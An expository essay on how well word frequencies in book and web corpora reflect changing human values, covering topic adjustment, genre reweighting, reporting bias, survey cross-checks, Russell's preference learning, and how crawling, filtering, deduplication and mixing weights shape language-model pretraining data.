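A null model of random phrases gives every word the same comparison. The linguist Andres Karjus and colleagues, in *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language*, give each word its own. Their method finds the 75 words most strongly associated with a target word, meaning those that occur near it much more often than their general frequency would lead one to expect. It then calculates how much those words have changed on average since the previous period:

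topic change = Σ aᵢ × [ln fᵢ(t) − ln fᵢ(t−1)] / Σ aᵢ

Here fᵢ(t) is the frequency of the i-th associated word in period t, aᵢ is the strength of its association with the target, and ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting the topic change from the change in the target word's log frequency leaves the part of the word's change that its topic doesn't explain.

In the Corpus of Historical American English, "payment" became much more common in the 1930s, but so did the words around it. Most of the rise therefore reflects more writing about money rather than a new preference for the word. Across about 10,000 nouns, topic change accounted for at least a quarter of the variation in frequency from one decade to the next.

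The researchers also tested the method on an artificial case in which they knew the cause of the change. They treated academic journals from 2005 to 2010 as one "period" and television and radio transcripts from the same years as the next, so only the kind of text changed. "Coefficient" and "carcinoma" became rarer, and "paparazzi" became more common. At its best, the method accounted for 73% of the variation in how much nouns changed. That is impressive for a method that has no information about genre, but it leaves 27% of the variation unexplained, even though the change was entirely artificial. In a study of values, that remainder could be mistaken for a real trend.

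The opposite risk is that the adjustment removes too much. Karjus and colleagues tested for this by planting invented synonyms that gradually replaced existing words in a corpus, and the adjustment left these replacements intact. But a study of values is usually about the rise or fall of a whole subject. If "virtue" becomes 40% less frequent and its associated words, such as "moral" and "honour", become 30% less frequent, the adjusted decline is only 14% (0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86). The method removes the rest even if people did write less about morality. It is therefore much better suited to studying why one word replaced another than whether people still wrote about virtue.

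### Small collections with good records

Alberto Acerbi found that words for emotions became rarer in Google's English books during the twentieth century, but the growth of technical writing could explain the decline. Olivier Morin and Acerbi later tested the result again in *Birth of the cool* (2016), using 408 positive and 499 negative terms from a standard word list.

The researchers began with the 2012 fiction dataset, which contains little technical writing, and again found a decline between 1900 and 2000. They then assembled two small collections with no books in common, and recorded each author's sex and age and each book's date, length and range of vocabulary. One collection has 200 books by 22 British authors who sold well in the nineteenth century. The other has 437 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, by authors whose names begin with L or R, letters picked at random.

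In each collection, emotion words fell by about 0.7 percentage points per century, from an average of about 4% of all words. In Google's fiction the fall was 0.4 points. Fewer positive words accounted for nearly all of the decline. The authors' sex and age didn't explain it, and in the Gutenberg collection, whether a book was fiction made no clear difference.

Morin and Acerbi's most useful check was to track emotion words within individual careers. If reserved authors had replaced emotional ones, or detective stories had replaced romances, the average could fall even though no one wrote differently. Of the 11 authors with the longest and most productive careers, nine used emotion words less often as the years passed. A change in which authors a library holds can't produce a decline within one author's work. Eleven is a small sample, but if each career were equally likely to go either way,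 nine or more would decline only about 3% of the time.

The collections end in 1923 and 1943, so they can't confirm what happened in the later twentieth century. They are also selective, because volunteers chose what to put on Project Gutenberg and the British authors had to be prominent enough to have at least one novel summarised on Wikipedia. Morin and Acerbi didn't record the type of novel, so they couldn't adjust for it. They argue that a shift between types is unlikely to explain the decline, which was about equally fast among famous novelists and among obscure writers of westerns and romances. Even with these limits, 637 books with good records are better evidence that writing itself changed than several million books without them.

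Using a corpus that other people have already balanced saves much of this work. *What should we call mental ill health?* counted 24 general terms for mental illness in both Google's books and a balanced corpus of American English. Use of the terms more than doubled in both over about 80 years, so a change in Google's mix of books is unlikely to be the only cause. An obvious next step is to run the same check on the 241 distorted phrases.

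The mix can change even in a balanced corpus, because the compilers balance broad categories such as fiction and news, not the kinds of novel or article within them. Karjus and colleagues found that even the broad mix in the Corpus of Historical American English differs somewhat between decades, and that topics tended to explain more of the change in word frequency where the mix differed most. The corpus also has enough data to track "God", but not a word as rare as "humbleness". Its 475 million words cover 20 decades, an average of about 24 million per decade. A word that occurs once per million therefore turns up about 24 times in a decade, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 20%.

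### Holding the shares fixed

When researchers know the kind of each text, they can remove the composition effect directly. They calculate a word's rate within each kind and combine the rates using the same shares for every year:

F*(t) = Σ w*_g × p_g(t)

Here p_g(t) is the word's rate in kind g in year t, as before, and w*_g is a share that the researcher has fixed.

Suppose that in 1980 a phrase occurs 140 times per million words in fiction and 100 times in other books, and that both rates rise by 10% by 2019. If fiction grows from 5% to 35% of the corpus, the overall rate rises from 102 to 125.4, or by 23%. With fiction fixed at 20%, it rises from 108 to 118.8, which is the true 10%. Bollen and colleagues did a version of this by subtracting fiction, which amounts to fixing its share at zero.

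The choice of shares matters when usage changes by different amounts in different kinds of text. If use of the phrase rose by 30% in fiction and not at all elsewhere, the overall rise would be 2% with fiction fixed at 5%, and 13% with fiction fixed at 35%. Neither figure is wrong, but researchers should also report the rate in each kind of text so that readers can see where usage changed.

Reweighting can't correct for differences that the labels don't record. If "non-fiction" contains legal treatises in 1980 and memoirs in 2019, fixing its share at 65% leaves that change in the result. Like the topic adjustment, reweighting also removes any real shift in what people chose to write.

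Finer labels would help with the first problem, and they exist for some collections. Broadstreet recommends HathiTrust+Bookworm, a tool that Schmidt built with Peter Organisciak and J. Stephen Downie. It graphs how often words appear in the HathiTrust digital library, and users can filter the books by library subject class and place of publication, so they could check whether "you always" became more common within psychology, history and law separately. The labels still contain errors, and the library has gaps. For books without labels, researchers can still use only the bounds described earlier.

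Broadstreet also suggests comparing both places and dates. The economists Sebastian Ottinger and Max Winkler studied newspapers in the American South after the election of 1892, when a biracial party, the Populists, threatened the Democratic elite. Stories meant to stir up racial hatred became more common, but only in newspapers affiliated with the Democrats. If archives had kept more sensational newspapers from those years, the increase should have appeared in the other papers too. Anyone who attributes the result to a change in the collection would have to explain why it affected only Democratic papers.

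## The step from word frequency to values

If the share of each kind of book in a corpus stayed fixed and the word "honesty" still became more common, writers would really be using it more. People might have come to value honesty more, but they might also be meeting more liars, following a political scandal, or teaching children a virtue that earlier generations took for granted.

Salience therefore differs from endorsement, which is how far people approve of what they are writing about. Suppose people write about honesty whenever somebody lies to them and they mind enough to complain. If lies become twice as common and people mind as much as before, mentions double, but if only half as many people mind, mentions stay the same even though honesty has lost half its support. The count depends on both how common lies are and how many people mind them, and no correction for the mix of texts can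 separate the two.

### What everyone accepts goes unsaid

Computer scientists ran into a similar problem when they tried to give machines common sense by extracting facts from text. Many assumed that the more often people mention something, the more common it is in the world. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) tested this assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, using word counts from about a trillion words of web text. They call the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias".

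| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my eyes", "her eyes" and so on | 18,455,030 | "my spleen", "her spleen" and so on | 47,216 |
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "hugged" | 610,040 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |

Almost everyone has a spleen, hugs are far more common than murders, and most races have more losers than winners. Gordon and Van Durme also compared mentions of crashes with American accident figures for 2006. There were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes that year, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often. That comes to about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. (The ratios are rough, because the web text also covers other years and countries.)

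Part of their explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People rarely write "the man with two legs", because readers assume two legs unless told otherwise.

These counts concern facts, so applying them to values requires an analogy, but it is a close one. People rarely state a norm that everybody accepts, just as they rarely mention that someone has two legs. Few people write that cannibalism is wrong, and a low count for that opinion is no sign that anyone doubts it.

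However, Gordon and Van Durme also suggest that people mention things they value even when they are unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire list the homes destroyed and the people hurt, but seldom the chipmunks killed. If so, people do write more about what matters to them, which supports premise 4, the step from salience to values. A word's frequency then reflects both how much people care about something and how far they can take it for granted.

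A constant reporting bias would do no harm to a trend, just as a constant bias in the choice of books does none. But this bias can change along with the value itself. Suppose people write about a norm mainly when they disagree about it, so that mentions follow the chance that two people picked at random take opposite sides. If a share p of the population accepts the norm, that chance is

2p(1 − p)

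Suppose a word for a norm appears in proportion to the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree about that norm. That chance is 18% when a tenth of people accept the norm, 50% when half do, and 9.5% when 95% do. A researcher whose data began at the halfway point would see the word's frequency fall by about four-fifths while support for the norm nearly doubled. Real writing doesn't follow this rule exactly, because people also praise agreed values in sermons and obituaries. But one would expect the count to fall both when a value is dying out and when nearly everyone has come to accept it.

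Researchers can still recover some unspoken beliefs from text. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. The same approach should work for values. "She confessed to reading his letters" implies that reading other people's letters is wrong, though the sentence contains no word for privacy or virtue. A study that counted what people confess to, boast of and make excuses for might reveal more about accepted norms than one that counted uses of the word "honesty".

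Language models, which learn from whole sentences, partly manage this. Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that such models estimate the plausibility of common but unspoken things better than raw counts would suggest. But the models also overestimated the plausibility of very rare things, which amplified the bias already in their training text.

### Whose values?

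Even if word frequency tracked what people cared about, it would still be unclear which people. A study might be about the people who wrote the books, those who bought and read them, or everyone alive at the time. It might also be about what any of these people would endorse after thinking through the consequences and hearing the objections. The same corpus can give quite different answers depending on which of these the study is about.

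A hypothetical corpus contains 90 scholarly books and 10 self-help books, all the same length. The scholars use "happiness" 10 times per million words and the self-help writers 200 times. The Google corpus is in effect a library, as Pechenick and colleagues put it, so it would count each title once and give a rate of 29 per million. That rate fairly describes what authors wrote. But if each scholarly book sells 500 copies and each self-help book 50,000, the rate across all copies sold is about 184 per million, more than six times as high.

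The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If the number of scholarly titles doubles and sales of the self-help books quadruple, the rate per title falls from 29 to 20 while the rate per copy sold rises from 184 to 192. Both figures are correct, because "happiness" has become less prominent in what people write but more prominent in what they buy.

Neither covers people who buy no books, or shows what buyers would endorse on reflection. Some may have bought a book about happiness because they were miserable, and may later decide they were chasing the wrong thing. Memoirs and works of philosophy contain some evidence about considered values, but only from people who published their reflections.

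What people write about can differ greatly from what they read about. Simon DeDeo (2022), in *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition*, reports that in Google's books from 1993, sentences beginning with "Derrida" were about half as common as those beginning with "Depression". But *Listening to Prozac* was a bestseller that year, so people surely read far more than twice as many sentences about depression as about Derrida. DeDeo says nobody has systematically studied how much this difference affects trends in the data.

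*The rise and fall of rationality in language* found that words for reasoning gave way to words for intuition after 1980. In Google's books, reasoning words outnumbered intuition words by about three to one in 1980, and by 2020 the two were roughly level. In a comment on the study, DeDeo repeated the count in four newspapers. The ratio of reasoning to intuition words in *The New York Times* also peaked around 1980, but the swing was much smaller than in the books. *The Guardian* peaked in the 1950s. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and the *Santa Fe New Mexican* peaked around the 1980s and then declined only weakly. None of the four showed the faster fall after 2000 that the original study had linked to social media.

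All four are newspapers, so a shift between genres as broad as fiction and science can't explain why they differ, but differences in their readers may. On 1 March 1950, the front page of *The New York Times* covered exchange rates, international strategy and a corruption inquiry. The Pittsburgh paper's front page had an essay on the beginning of Lent, a report on a local murder and the story "Death ends career of dopey leopard". Anyone who claims that "society" became more rational in those years has to decide which of these front pages represents it.

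Texts from earlier centuries represent a narrower group of people. In Science News' *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?*, the psychologist Nicolas Baumard notes that only some people could afford books or had time for paintings, and says of such research, "What we are studying is a fraction of humanity." Gordon and Van Durme retell a story about Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer. Cyc once inferred that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it had information about from that time were famous. A historian would not make that mistake about fame but could more easily make it about values, because the opinions of people who left no writing are missing from the record.

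Books once served mainly a wealthy elite and later served the general public. Even if novels made up one-third of a corpus in both 1820 and 1990, they would be written by and for different sorts of people. If the word "duty" became less common in those novels, the elite might have lost interest in duty, or authors from outside the elite might never have used the word as much. Reweighting by genre can't show which explanation is right, but records of authors' backgrounds might.

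### Checking books against surveys

Argument alone cannot settle how well books reflect people, so some researchers have compared word counts with independent measurements. Hills, Proto and Sgroi (2015) did this for happiness in *Historical Analysis of National Subjective Wellbeing Using Millions of Digitized Books*, using an index they built from books digitized by Google. An extended version of the study appeared in 2019.

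The index relies on ratings in which volunteers score words by how good or bad they feel. On the English scale, which runs from 1 to 9, "ability" scores 7 and "abandon" 2.84. For each country and year, the index is

Σ vⱼ × pⱼ

where vⱼ is the rating of word j and pⱼ is that word's share of all the rated words in that year's books. It is therefore the average pleasantness of the vocabulary.

The researchers compared it with the Eurobarometer, a survey in which the European Commission asks people how satisfied they are with their lives. They used 104 pairs of figures from Britain, Germany and Italy between 1973 and 2009. After they removed each country's average level, the correlation was 0.53, higher than the 0.36 between life satisfaction and national income. The relationship also remained after they adjusted for anything that affected all three countries in the same year. This adjustment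 should remove at least part of the effect of a change in Google's suppliers.

This is evidence that books carry information about a population's mood, but a correlation of 0.53 means that the index accounts for only about 28% of the variation. The correlation also differed widely between countries. It was 0.84 in Italy, 0.45 in Britain and 0.18 in Germany, where the index would have been almost useless. Year-to-year changes were positively correlated, but not to a statistically significant degree. The index may therefore follow slow trends better than yearly ups and downs, and two slow trends can easily correlate by chance.

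The researchers then used the index for the years since 1820, although they could check it only from 1973 onwards. As one would expect, it fell during wars and rose with income and life expectancy. But the sizes of these effects varied with the version of the analysis. A year of internal conflict was equivalent to a 50% drop in national income in the 2015 version and a drop of about 30% in the 2019 version. The researchers thought the index overstated happiness in Germany in the 1940s, because the Nazis censored gloomy accounts of the regime.

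Hills and colleagues cautioned in 2015 against long-term comparisons because the kinds of text people write have changed so much. Hills adds in *Our unfolding happiness*, a later summary for general readers, that writers in the past "were not the same kind of people". The team deals with some of these problems by comparing countries in the same years, which helps as long as the countries' books changed in similar ways.

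Richey and Taylor (2019), in *Google Books Ngrams and Political Science*, ran two checks on subjects that political scientists study. For Italy, France, Germany and Israel, they compared how often books in the national language mention "political corruption" with each country's score on Transparency International's corruption index, and found a strong correlation. They also found that "Asian American", "Latino" and "Hispanic" became much more common as these populations grew after the 1965 US immigration reform. They conclude that the Ngrams data can stand in for things that are otherwise hard to measure.

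The second check is weaker. Almost any two series that rise steeply after 1965 will correlate, and the labels may also have spread because they replaced older names. The result for corruption is more impressive, since it held in four languages, but it counts against treating a word's frequency as a sign of approval. If Italians write more about corruption when there is more of it, a rise in "honesty" might equally mean that honesty has become a concern.

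Surveys of morality show how much public talk can differ from experience. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) analyses 177 survey questions, put to Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had declined, and they were no more likely to say so in recent decades than in earlier ones. The paper also analyses 107 questions about the present, each used at least twice between 1965 and 2020, with 4.5 million respondents in total. Many were about specific behaviour, such as whether the respondent had been mugged or had carried a stranger's shopping in the past year. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

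A corpus full of complaints about moral decline would therefore be good evidence that people believed morals were declining, but poor evidence that they were. The Roman historian Livy made the same complaint 2,000 years ago. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, so people in the past seem kinder. If so, people should perceive no decline in the years before they were born, because they have no memories of those years, and Mastroianni and Gilbert found that they don't. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* reproduced all four findings of that experiment.

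The 0.3% figure doesn't rule out a modest decline, because individual answers vary so much that even a noticeable trend explains little of the variation. If the share of people answering "yes" fell evenly from 54% to 46% over the whole period, the year would explain only about 0.2% of the variation. But that eight-point fall is only about 0.16 standard deviations, whereas people asked in 2020 to rate the kindness and honesty of others put the decline since 2000 at about 0.7. Any decline the surveys missed is therefore probably much smaller than the one people perceive.

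These results make it harder to infer from the growing rarity of virtue words that Americans behaved worse, at least from 1965 on. They don't contradict the finding that the words became rarer, since Kesebir and Kesebir claimed only that people wrote about virtue less.

Changes in how people apply a word can distort survey answers too. Mastroianni and Gilbert point out that Los Angeles residents might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, though there was far more of it in 2022. "Honest" may work in the same way, with each generation judging by its own standard. Survey researchers can largely avoid this by asking about specific acts, because "Did you let a stranger go ahead of you in line?" means much the same in any decade, but word counts have no equivalent safeguard.

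None of these studies tests premise 4 directly. Hills and colleagues measured mood, Richey and Taylor measured corruption and population, and Mastroianni and Gilbert didn't count words. A direct test would take a value that pollsters have asked about in the same terms for decades, such as obedience in children, and check whether words for it become more or less common as support for it in the polls rises or falls. The test would need many values and several countries, because a single pair of trends might match by chance.

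### What the written record can tell a machine

People who defend using text can reasonably say that nothing better exists for most of history. Researchers can't survey people who have died, but at least 160 million different books have been published since Gutenberg. Bollen and colleagues grant that books are not an unbiased reflection of language, but insist that they are "not uncoupled" from social and psychological change and call them a treasure trove for anyone who interprets them carefully.

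Studying how writers use a word can provide information that its frequency leaves out. Scholars of ancient China had long disagreed about whether early Chinese writers distinguished mind from body. Edward Slingerland's team gathered passages containing *xin*, roughly "heart", from over 600 texts written before 221 BC. They sorted 60 random passages by how the word was used, noting where it contrasted with words for the body, and then applied the same categories to the rest. Slingerland considers the resulting evidence for a distinction overwhelming.

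In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. In an essay for the website Edge, he says one reason for optimism is that what people have written and filmed contains plenty of data about human actions and "our attitudes to those actions". He compares this to customary international law, which lawyers derive from what states habitually do out of a sense of obligation.

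Russell uses "preferences" to mean something broader than moral values. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says he wants machines to know how desirable people find anything "from pizza to paradise", and that he prefers to avoid the word "values" because it suggests moral judgement.

The appeal to attitudes answers part of the problem of salience. A machine that starts out uncertain can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

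P(preferences | text) ∝ P(text | preferences) × P(preferences)

The left side is how probable a set of preferences is after reading the text. The last term is how probable it was beforehand, and the middle term is how likely people with those preferences would be to write that text. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the machine is choosing between two accounts of a society, one in which people object strongly to lying but rarely encounter it, and another in which they object only mildly but encounter it constantly. Both accounts might predict the same number of mentions of "honesty", in which case counting the word would not help the machine choose between them, however many books it read. Now suppose that people condemn 80% of the lies they describe in the first account and 20% in the second. If the machine reads ten independent descriptions of lies and finds eight condemned,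 the odds in favour of the first account rise by a factor of 4⁸ / 4², or 4,096.

But the calculation works only if the machine already has the right values for the 80% and the 20%, which depend on how people's attitudes affect what they write. Novelists may punish liars because readers expect it, and officials may condemn lying while lying themselves. If the percentages are wrong, more text will lead the machine to assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

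DeDeo's doubts matter most here. According to the Santa Fe Institute, he regards the relationship between the written record and people's minds as a fundamental question for the future of psychology. In the rationality study, a rise in reasoning words might mean that people reasoned more in private, that they more often had to justify themselves to others, or only that a scientific style had gained prestige, so that writers used "conclude" where they would once have used "imagine". The American officials who planned the Vietnam War wrote in highly logical language, but, as the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued from the leaked Pentagon Papers, they were inventing justifications for decisions they had already made.

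DeDeo thinks that words usually reflect thoughts more closely than this. Even people who write insincerely can't be sure that others are doing the same, so a change in public language affects how everyone expects everyone else to think and act. There are also limits to how far a society can distort the meaning of ordinary words. The Pentagon Papers may be a rare case in which the language lost nearly all connection to what its writers believed.

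Text and values are probably linked, but nobody has measured the link well enough to supply the middle term of Bayes' rule for a word like "duty". Under Russell's proposal, a machine can also learn from living people by asking them questions, watching what they choose and letting them correct it. He acknowledges difficulties that more evidence won't remove, such as how to weigh one person's preferences against another's and what to do when a person's preferences change.

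## What goes into a pretraining corpus

Machines that learn people's preferences from text, as Stuart Russell proposes, will learn them from whatever text their developers have collected. For language models that is mostly web pages, and a page has to get through several steps to be included. Suppose a church in Manila posts a sermon in English and Tagalog. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, first has to reach the church's site. The developer's software then has to accept the sermon as English, give it a high enough quality score and keep it when removing duplicates. Finally, the developer decides how much weight to give web pages compared with books, code and encyclopedias.

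Like a library's buying and scanning, all the steps before the weighting let some kinds of text through more often than others. Weighting has no equivalent in a library. Let m_k be the weight of source k and a_gk the share of that source's surviving text that is of kind g. The share of kind g in training is then

w_g = Σ m_k × a_gk

where the sum runs over all the sources. A developer can change this share overnight by changing the weights, even if nobody writes or collects anything new.

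### Which pages the crawler reaches

Most open training sets start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that crawls the web. It knows of far more pages than it can save. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, explains that it chooses among them mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links from other sites:

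H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from site y to site x. A national newspaper that thousands of sites link to scores much higher than the Manila church, which has links from only a few parish pages.

Ostendorff simulated a crawl that could collect only a tenth of the available pages. The crawl reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .ph) when it took the most central sites first, and 422 when it took sites in random order. Prioritizing central sites therefore gives well-connected sites a larger share of the crawl and leaves out many of the web's smaller national and specialist domains.

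Common Crawl doesn't systematically fetch more of the pages that developers later keep, though. Across 5.65 million sites, the share of a site's pages that it had fetched was almost unrelated to the share that passed a quality filter (correlation −0.08). In one crawl from early 2024, Common Crawl had the URLs of about 58 million pages that would probably have passed but didn't fetch them. Many were on the sites of newspapers and scholarly archives, and 23% were on .uk sites. This estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones.

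Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl, doesn't consider this a defect, because the archive is meant to be a broad sample of the web. But the paper proposes a crawler that would score three pages from each site and fetch more from the sites that scored well. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling every site equally. It could also reduce the share of pages from languages and regions that the scoring software rates poorly. If Common Crawl adopted it, the make-up of the archive could change sharply in a single year.

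The archive is already very uneven geographically. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a training set Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of its pages. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and the Philippines 0.1% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where the writer lives, since a Filipino church may well rent space on an American server. But *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which assigns pages to regions by their web addresses, also finds that the amount of text on cultural topics varies more than 100-fold between regions.

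### Language and quality filters

Filters remove most of what the crawler saves. The English pages in C4's snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens. Simple rules, such as dropping lines without closing punctuation, cut this to 198 billion. Google's researchers then removed every document containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which left 156 billion.

This blocklist removed about 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the tokens. A long document is more likely to contain a listed word, so long texts lose share whatever their subject. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to sort documents by variety of English and found that the blocklist removed 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or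 politics.

To build a quality filter, a developer trains a classifier to tell trusted text from random web pages, then favours pages that resemble the trusted text. For OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), the trusted text was Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas.

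These effects were modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and the characteristics of a school and its area together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by 5 points. If the pronoun studies of individualism were repeated on web text, a stricter filter in later years could therefore make "I" and "you" rarer even if people's writing hadn't changed.

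*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The results also suggest that quality filters select largely by subject. A filter like GPT-3's placed 27% of pages from news and media sites in the top-scoring tenth of all pages, and 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth.

Even software that only checks whether a page is in English is more likely to keep pages on some subjects than on others. When Lucy and colleagues kept the tenth of pages that one common detector rated most clearly English, 21% of pages from religious sites survived, about twice the average. Developers set a much lower cut-off, so the usual effect is smaller, but a count of words like "pray" would still depend on where it is set. The Manila sermon's subject would therefore make it more likely to be kept, but its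 Tagalog paragraphs would make it less likely, because all four language detectors gave lower scores to regions whose pages contained more non-English paragraphs. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

Filters that developers describe with the same word can also score text in opposite ways. Ostendorff found that the quality classifier for DCLM, an open corpus, gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while a classifier for Nemotron-CC, another open corpus, scored English sites higher. Even a single filter can be stricter in one language than in another. *propella-1* (2026) compared text in six European languages that had gone through the same pipeline and found that the quality and type of content differed substantially between them.

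### Whose writing the newer filters remove

Later audits cover more corpora and filters. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports how much African American Language appears in 12 training corpora. The share ranged from 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational. FineWeb-Edu is drawn from FineWeb, where the share is about 0.03%, so selecting for educational content cut it roughly thirtyfold. Of 16 automated filters, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans.

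These percentages depend on the classifier that labelled the documents. It is the one Dodge and colleagues had used, and it was trained on tweets. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23% of the texts the classifier was most sure about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so the 42% removal rate may partly reflect how the blocklist treats pages about hip-hop. A corpus can also contain a group's words without containing much of what its members wrote. The native speakers judged that about half of the texts that did have these features were probably not by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating the style on social media.

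Other audits count the people mentioned in texts. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five samples from Common Crawl and measured how many each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" groups include people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
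|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on popular web pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the blocklist and the toxicity classifier, but not for the quality filters, which remove far more text and more mentions of men than of women. Women make up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The blocklist lowers this to 21.2%, while the filter based on popular web pages raises it to 24.7%. An audit that covered only filters for harmful text would get the direction of the overall change wrong.

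A follow-up paper, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports on sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these sentences, C4's blocklist flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). It flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. Because these percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how much of all writing about each group the filters remove.

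Suppose the blocklist flags 1% of sentences about each of two groups, and other filters flag a further 0.3% of sentences about the first group and 1% about the second. The blocklist then accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50% about the second, although it flags both groups at the same rate and the second group loses a larger share of its text overall.

In the study's human check, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. By design, the sample included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters may do better on ordinary text.

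These audits all rely on filters that developers have described well enough for others to rebuild. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most of the recent ones came without filtering code. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of filtering for harmful content. Outsiders can't calculate the mix of texts behind these models, just as users of Google's word counts can't calculate the mix of books behind the counts.

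### Removing duplicates

A lot of text on the web is duplicated. Hundreds of sites carry the same news agency story, and thousands share a privacy policy. Developers remove most of the duplicates because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Typically, software compares short runs of words and keeps one page from each group of near-identical pages.

Removing duplicate pages can nearly erase a word from a corpus. Suppose 300 of 10,000 equally long pages are copies of a prayer that contains the word "mercy", and no other page uses the word. Removing the duplicates leaves one copy of the prayer among 9,701 pages, which cuts the word's frequency by 99.7%.

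Removing duplicates makes a corpus resemble a library with one copy of each book, where new readers of Tolkien add nothing to the count of "Frodo". But the number of copies of a web page doesn't measure how many people read it. An essay with ten million readers may exist at a single address, while a returns policy that almost nobody reads appears on thousands of shop sites. Copies show what people chose to repost, and often what software reposted automatically. Removing them discards real evidence about values if 300 congregations each decided to post a prayer, but very little if one company built all 300 sites from a template.

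Other steps also bring popularity back, which doesn't happen in a library. Common Crawl favours sites that many others link to. OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supply 75% of its documents, with the BBC and *The Guardian* at the top. Links and upvotes measure popularity with people who run websites and with Reddit users, 71% of whom were male in 2016. Even after duplicates are removed, popularity therefore shapes a web corpus more than it shapes a library, and it reflects the tastes of a narrower group than the reading public.

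The method of removing duplicates also affects how quickly the web seems to change. Suppose a page has been online since 2014 and the crawler saves it every year. If the developer removes duplicates only within each year's crawl, the page counts again every year, which can make change seem slower. If the developer removes them across all years and keeps the earliest copy, the page counts only in 2014 and later years contain only new text, which can make change seem faster.

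### Mixing weights

Dodge and colleagues give the mix for GPT-3. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60% of the training data, pages linked from Reddit 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3% (the figures are rounded). These weights don't have to match the sizes of the sources. If a source holds n tokens and has weight m in a training run of T tokens, the model sees each of its tokens on average

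m × T / n

times. Suppose a developer has 900 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion from an encyclopedia, and trains on 500 billion tokens, 3% of them from the encyclopedia. The model sees each encyclopedia token 1.5 times and each web token 0.54 times, so a sentence in the encyclopedia counts nearly three times as much as a sentence on the web.

Developers usually choose weights by training models on different mixes and comparing their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. They aren't trying to represent people, and the benchmarks would hardly detect a failure to do so. Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks draw on sources such as video captions and academic exams, which are unlikely to contain African American Language. Removing all African American Language from the mix would therefore lower a model's scores little, if at all. *FineWeb-CLaR* found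 no benchmark for 21% of the combinations of region and cultural topic that it checked.

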